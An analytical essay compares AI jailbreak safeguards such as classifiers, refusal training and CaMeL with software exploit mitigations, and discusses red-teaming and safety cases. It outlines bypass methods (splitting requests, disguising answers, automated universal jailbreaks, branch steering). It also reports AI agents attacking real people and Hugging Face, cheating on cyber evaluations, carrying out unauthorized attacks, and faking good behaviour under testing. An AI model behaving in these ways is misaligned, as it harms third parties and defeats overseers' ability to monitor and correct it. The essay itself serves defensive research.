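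Anthropic's researchers then looked for weaknesses in the original design and built successors. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attribute the weaknesses to checking inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could get past the input classifier by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces, or past the output classifier by having the model disguise its answer. Their main change was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. To save money, they then added a cheap first classifier that checks everything and passes only the suspicious tenth or so to the expensive one.

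They compared the versions by how often paid attackers found a serious hole, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The costs in this table follow from the ratios they report, with the older design set to 100:

| Design | Serious holes | Attack queries | Holes per 100,000 queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
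| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 |

The counts are so small that one more hole in the exchange classifier would have raised its rate by half, so the apparent halving could be partly luck. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

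The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the guarded model already produces as it writes, and uses another probe to support the stronger classifier. It needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got all eight answers in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. All the researchers work at Anthropic, so, as with Apple's tests, the company was evaluating its own defense.

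Overhead kept complete bounds checking and data-flow integrity out of ordinary software for years. The overhead of classifiers fell quickly, and so did their false alarms. A memory check that wrongly stopped one access in 2,000 would crash every program immediately, but a chat service can remain usable with one mistaken refusal in 2,000 exchanges.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

Outside testers at AISI still found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested by the time it published its trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025. They bypassed the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart. The earlier model took an expert 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new method and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much work.

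AISI found almost no correlation between models' capability, measured by their scores on a hard science test, and their resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). It concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same results, gives the same explanation for the 40-fold difference.

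Even a well-funded safeguard protects against only some harms. On the same model, jailbreaks for other harms were often much easier to find than those for biological misuse, and the model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Stack canaries had a similar gap, because the compiler's rules left some functions without one, including a function in FreeBSD's file server.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expresses the effort in money. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automatically assembled prompts against four models, and counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain:

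| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all domains, $24 for cyber attacks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

FAR.AI calls the leaderboard a floor and says it does not certify any model as secure. The prompts recombine known techniques, much as the first tests of CFI reused known exploits, and FAR.AI says an expert would find many more ways to bypass the safeguards. The low prices are therefore more informative than the high ones. An attacker can also choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so the strongest safeguards protect the public only from harms that require the most capable models.

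Hours and dollars measure how difficult a safeguard is to bypass, and automation reduces that difficulty. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Seven hours of an expert's time may therefore be a poor guide to how much effort the same attack takes a year later, just as adapting a kernel exploit stopped being much of an obstacle once an agent could do it cheaply.

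### Who moves last

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection and showed that attacks tailored to a particular defense got past most of them. Published defenses stay fixed while researchers attack them, but a company can change a defense on its own servers at any time.

The largest difference from exploit mitigations is probably that anyone trying to jailbreak a hosted model has to send the attempts to the company that defends it. Cunningham and colleagues' paid attackers needed more than 50,000 queries per serious hole even against the weakest design, and a company that logs requests could notice that much suspicious traffic and close the accounts. By contrast, an attacker can study a released copy of Windows at home for months, and the defenses change only when users install an update, which may take months to arrive, as in the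 Android study by Shehada and Qian.

The public demo left out this advantage because Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the seven days. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated them after the first success. The demo also helped attackers by automatically grading each answer. A real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they work.

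Companies now use this advantage in several ways:

- OpenAI writes in the system card for GPT-5.6, its published account of the model's testing, that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. It also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching for universal jailbreaks automatically, which would take one such chip about 80 years.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a program in which researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic for review.
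- After a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples and disputed the claim. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content.
- A company can withdraw a model altogether. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12, 2026, it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user because new US export controls barred foreign nationals and it could not check nationality quickly enough. It restored access on July 1.

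When safeguards change quickly, outsiders may never test the version that people use. According to the news site The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final configuration. A company may also miss jailbreaks when it reviews its own traffic, because a conversation disguised well enough to get past a classifier may also get past a later search that relies on similar tools.

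Developers can update classifiers faster than refusal training, because adding a category to a constitution and generating new examples doesn't require retraining the guarded model. CaMeL depends less on updates because it enforces a rule instead of looking for patterns that attackers can learn to avoid. Even an attacker who knows the whole design cannot add a step to the plan unless the software that enforces the rule has a bug. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a weakness in that software. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and features inherited from Python, such as types that can change while a program runs, make it hard to guarantee where information may flow.

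### What the attacker can do with the rest

The operations that a software mitigation still allowed were usually enough for an attacker to do everything they wanted. Answers from a guarded model are harder to combine. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to build a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to nearly every question along the way, and usually can't tell whether an answer is right. They therefore focus on universal jailbreaks. By this reasoning, a person who gets four answers out of ten has much less than 40% of what they need, though an expert with a single gap in their knowledge might need only one answer.

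Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that split up requests and disguise answers. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. By comparison, a ROP chain computes exactly what injected code would. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because attackers could look for a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

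The help a model is permitted to give is more likely to be enough for a cyber attack than for a weapon. An attacker can check whether an exploit works by running it, so a wrong answer is only a small setback. Finding flaws is also much of an attacker's work, so a model that is allowed to do it for defenders can help attackers too. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and designs its safeguards to make large-scale malicious use harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working kernel exploits in the Android study, so that gap may not protect anyone for long. Anthropic says that no tester had found a universal cyber jailbreak for Fable 5 after thousands of hours, but that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrower ones. It also says many users have complained that Fable 5's safeguards are too broad.

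In CaMeL, untrusted data can still choose among the paths in the plan. In the invoice example, the plan pays anything under $200 and asks the user about anything else. If a dishonest sender writes $190 for a job that never happened, the assistant pays without asking. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this branch steering and does not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity. The same thing happened in the data-only attack on the administrator variable, where every step was legal and only the data was false. The policy check limits the damage, since a sender with no saved account gets nothing. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, while completing a comparable number of tasks. A benchmark whose attackers mostly try to add new actions would be a weak test of branch steering.

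### Models that anyone can download

A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can no longer monitor its use or respond to misuse. AISI notes that anyone holding the weights can cheaply remove refusal training and switch off any classifier, and that the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's computer. A software vendor is better placed because it can offer an update that most users want, whereas these safeguards are meant to stop the person running the copy.

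Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would still work after the release, because an attacker can't switch on knowledge that the model never learned. AISI found early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but considers it unclear how precisely developers can do it. Filtering the data is the nearest AI equivalent of memory safety, because it tries to remove the problem instead of blocking its use. An attacker could still try to teach the model the missing material.

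Open models lag closed ones by four to eight months, according to external data that AISI cites. A safeguard on a hosted model therefore has a limited life, because a freely available model without it may soon be just as capable. AISI accepts this limit, but argues that strong defenses on the best models delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes easily and widely available. The delay creates an "adaptation buffer", which is useful only if people use the time to prepare other protection.

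### When the model is the source of the harm

All of this assumes that a person wants something harmful and a model stands in the way, but several incidents in 2026 involved no such person. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber skills test in which AI agents, given internet access for the task, took sustained action against real people outside the test. *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) lists similar incidents involving AI companies' own agents and reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organizations. AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

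Nobody had studied a safeguard and designed a prompt around it, so the premise that the attacker moves second doesn't apply in its usual form. A canary that a skilled attacker can bypass still catches an accidental overflow, and a safeguard that a determined expert can bypass might still stop a model that strays by mistake. But an agent that is trying hard to finish a task may try one route after another until something works. If one of those routes goes around a safeguard, the agent will have done some of what an adversary does, without any wish to cause harm.

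The three safeguards are also poorly placed to catch a model that itself misbehaves. A classifier trained to recognize weapons instructions is unlikely to flag an ordinary-looking network command, and refusal training mostly concerns what users ask for. CaMeL would confine an agent to its plan, but the privileged model writes that plan and is assumed to be trustworthy. If that model misbehaves, separating trusted from untrusted data won't catch it, although the policy check before each action might.

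Companies therefore also run monitors that watch what agents do. Testing a monitor against clumsy misbehavior may overstate how well it works, as testing canaries against old exploits overstated their strength. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy in such a test can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable.

After its own incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened control over internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Restricting network access works like a sandbox in that it depends only on the agent having no other way out, so testers don't have to predict what the agent will try.

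## How much should a safety case rely on a category-wide safeguard?

Some AI developers have begun to make safety cases for their models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how they should apply to the most advanced AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any leading developer continues a large run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

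"The model has strong safeguards" is not a useful claim in a safety case, because no evidence could show it to be false. A useful claim specifies the harm, the attacker and the assumptions. If the case also estimates risk, it needs a number for either the probability that the safeguard fails or the effort an attacker needs to get past it. The list of cyber harms for Fable 5 defines the scope of such a claim. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block exploit writing but not every search for software flaws, and it leaves fraud without malware to other safeguards.

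### What a developer can claim

A developer can sometimes claim that a class of failure no longer exists. For example, safe Rust code cannot use an object after freeing it. To support such a claim, the developer must show that the guarantee covers every case within its scope and check whatever lies outside it. The claim fails in the parts the guarantee doesn't cover, such as flawed unsafe code in Rust's own libraries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an AI counterpart, the "inability" case, which argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. This case relies on testing, so it fails if the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the ability, or if someone later teaches it to the model.

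A developer may instead claim that a rule, such as W^X, holds under stated assumptions. Engineers can verify that the processor enforces W^X, but the safety case must also show that nothing the rule permits can cause the harm. ROP showed that W^X doesn't meet this second requirement. A rule can also fail if an assumption is wrong. CFI relied on page protections, for example, but a data-only attack on ProFTPD could use the dynamic linker to switch them off.

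For refusal training and classifiers, a safety case can realistically claim that a stated attacker needs more time, money or skill than without them. ASLR on 32-bit systems gave this kind of protection, and the attack on Apache took 216 seconds on average to defeat it. The evidence has to come from attackers who know the defense and are at least as capable as those in the claim. Even then, the claim can become false without any change to the defended system if someone finds a leak or builds a better tool. For example, language models made kernel exploits easier to adapt.

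### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A red team is a group that a developer pays to attack the developer's own system. Google DeepMind noted in a 2025 paper that red teaming can measure how hard it is to access a dangerous ability, but that more research is needed to relate the result to overall risk. A month later, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposed one way to relate them.

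In one example safety case, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below some threshold. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Red-teamers may rephrase or split requests, take them in any order and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer records how long each red-teamer needs, and adds time whenever the safeguards would have banned their account.

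A model then converts this time into risk:

```
expected harm per year = a × D × average of p(t)

   a      attempts per year
   D      damage if an attempt succeeds
   p(t)   chance of success after spending time t
```

The developer averages the chance of success over how long different people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards lower the result by making the same progress take longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice with an unguarded assistant makes ten useful requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 300 requests, or 30 days. If the red team's results imply that getting 300 answers past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches 10% only after 90 days. If ten people a year would persist for 30 days but only two of them for 90, the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.2, plus a small amount for the chance that the other eight succeed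 before giving up. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant, because the safety case covers only the risk the assistant adds.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and admit that some are false, but argue that a developer can choose conservative values. The history of software casts the most doubt on the assumption that novices will make the same requests as before, in the same order, and only spend more time on them. When memory became non-executable, attackers changed methods instead of spending longer on the old one. The red team covers part of this risk because it is allowed to use any trick to obtain an answer, but it cannot cover a route to harm for which the experts wrote no requests, and the evidence that no such route exists is expert judgment.

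The example also covers only some kinds of misuse. Clymer and colleagues say the argument is hard to make if there are many routes to harm or if a few answers are enough to cause it. Both are often true of computer attacks. The researchers call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but they think it is better than having none.

### When layers fail together

A developer who doubts one safeguard can add others, but how much this helps depends on how correlated their failures are. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If the techniques always fail together, the probability is 0.1, the same as with one technique.

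Most real systems are somewhere in between. Suppose an attacker has to get past a canary, ASLR and a sandbox, and has a 0.1 chance against each. If these are independent, the chance of beating all three is 0.001. Now suppose there is also a 0.2 chance that the program has a leak that reveals both the canary and the addresses. An attacker with the leak only has to beat the sandbox:

```
leak exists:   0.2 × 0.1     = 0.0200
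no leak:       0.8 × 0.001   = 0.0008
total                          0.0208
```

The total is about 21 times the first estimate, and 96% of it comes from the case with the leak. A fourth layer that also depends on a secret in the leaked memory would reduce the total only to 0.0201. A fourth layer that the leak does not affect, and that attackers also beat one time in ten, would reduce it to 0.0021.

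Testing each layer separately still underestimates the chance that an attacker gets past all of them. If testers count leaks, they will find that attackers beat the canary 28% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and the same for ASLR. Multiplying 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.1 gives 0.0078, which is too low by a factor of about 2.7 because the same leak can defeat both the canary and ASLR. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the developer has to estimate the probability of the common cause directly.

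The numbers are invented, but software has had many single causes that weaken several mitigations at once. One leak of stack memory can reveal both a canary and a return address. In the attack by Bittau and colleagues, the server created its workers by copying, which exposed the canary and then the addresses. A leaked kernel pointer can reveal both an address and a memory tag.

AI safeguards can also fail for the same reason. Refusal training and classifiers both rely on text, so a disguised request that gets past one may get past others. Account bans depend on the classifiers too, because the company has no reason to ban a user whose requests look harmless. Clymer and colleagues account for this well by having their red team attack the text-based safeguards together and by applying the time penalty for a ban only when the safeguards would have detected something.

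Theft of the model's weights would be the closest counterpart to an address leak, because refusals, classifiers and bans would all stop working at once. The example case covers this possibility in one line, which says that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. A real safety case would depend on that judgment as much as on the whole red-team exercise.

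Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models themselves behave safely against seven things that might cause the techniques to fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer's unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these causes of failure. They therefore say researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails for different reasons to a more reliable one that fails along with the rest. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't provide the probabilities needed for a calculation like the one above.

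*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if related models write, defend and test software, the testing model will tend to miss the flaws that the writing model introduced. Google DeepMind recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, or using outside partners. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training sandboxes. This is a demanding test, but the warning about related models would apply if similar models had helped to build the sandboxes.

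### The attack nobody has tried

Measurements of how hard safeguards are to break cover only attacks that somebody tried, but a test with no successes still gives some information. In the tests of Anthropic's newest classifiers, attackers spent more than 1,700 hours without getting all eight answers in full detail. If successes arrive at random at a constant rate of one per 570 hours, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,700 hours. So the test rules out, with roughly 95% confidence, only rates higher than one success per 570 hours, which is about a week and a half of full-time work for ten people. Even this limit applies only to attackers with the same skills and ideas as the testers.

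Another possible guide is how long earlier defenses lasted before someone published a way past them:

| Defense | Introduced | Time to a public bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable stack on Linux | April 1997 | Weeks |
| Libraries moved to addresses with a zero byte | August 1997 | About 5 months |
| Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement | September 2025 | About 8 months |
| Anthropic's classifiers in a public demo | February 2025 | Under a week |

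The time it took to bypass past mitigations is a weak guide to how long a new one will last. The cases all have a known bypass, the bypasses differ in how much they gave the attacker, and someone may have found an earlier one and not disclosed it. The time also depends on how many people are trying. Control-flow integrity (CFI) went almost a decade before the 2014 attacks, mainly because hardly anyone used it. A forecast based on these figures could range from days to many months, and would probably be too optimistic now that AI models do much of the work of finding bypasses.

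Clymer and colleagues avoid the forecast by assuming that a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working completely, then simulating what follows. With their example numbers, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, because a novice needs a long time to turn answers into harm. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing the danger. The safety case therefore holds even if nobody predicted the technique, provided the developer notices it within about two months.

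In a safety case, it seems right for the developer to count the delay that a category-wide safeguard has been shown to cause, but also to check that the remaining protection is enough if the safeguard fails completely. The important comparison is then between the time needed to notice and fix a bypass and the time an attacker needs to do harm. For a weapon that takes a novice months to make, a hosted model with a weak classifier and a fast response could be safer than one with a strong classifier and no response plan.

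The same reasoning does little to support a safety case when harm happens quickly. In the Android study, the agent needed a median of 14.3 hours to build a successful kernel exploit, so a promise to respond within a month would be useless. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open problem. If a model's weights are public, the developer cannot respond at all.

The simulation has a weakness even for slow harms, because it assumes that a published jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. A working method may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, as published software exploits do, and that would shorten the three months.

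### Expiry dates and triggers

A claim about how much effort an attack takes should have an expiry date, since it describes attackers at one time. A claim that a rule holds can last longer if its assumptions stay true, but somebody has to keep checking them. For example, in 2025 Clymer and colleagues relied on the judgment that language models could not fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. By September 2026, OpenAI was advising developers to track whether models recognize that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

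Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. Six months is longer than several of the intervals in the table, so the triggers matter more than the date. Both of these triggers are changes to OpenAI's own product. A case that depends on a safeguard also needs triggers for changes among attackers:

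- a bypass of a similar safeguard at another company
- a sharp fall in the cost of a known attack
- a finding that one weakness defeats several layers
- a freely available model that can do what the safeguard is meant to prevent

Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks lets reviewers raise a rating if a jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings, or if it exploits something so basic that a fix is unlikely soon. Reviewers cannot lower a rating below the calculated score.

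A trigger works only if the developer hears about the problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards, so he has an interest in better reporting channels, but the point is directly relevant to the month that Clymer and colleagues allow.

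### What developers say about their own safeguards

Developers now acknowledge that these safeguards can fail. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* states that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defenses, and Anthropic called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible" when it released Fable 5. The company relies on several layers of defense and on finding serious jailbreaks before malicious users do.

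The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 tested how quickly Anthropic could respond to a bypass. The US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and access returned within three weeks, less than the month in the 2025 example. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests. The episode is a poor test of whether Anthropic would detect a bypass, because the researchers' report had already reached the government and a criminal would not have written one. Anthropic also found that weaker models could reproduce the results, so the bypass probably gave attackers nothing new.

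OpenAI's plans cover models that misbehave on their own in more detail. Its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, which led the company to conclude that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now uses four layers of protection and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when it is least sure of a model's intentions, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines also recommend an alert that automatically pauses a training run, which cuts the response time from weeks to moments. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not models already in use. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

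The promises are also hard to check from outside. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The whole example case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the developer restricting access when the estimated risk gets too high, so a framework without a threshold or a decision-maker could not support it.

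*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on November 30, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits and show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested comparing models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity can indicate how capable a model is, but it does not measure how hard the model's monitor is to evade, so each developer would still need adaptive tests of the monitor.
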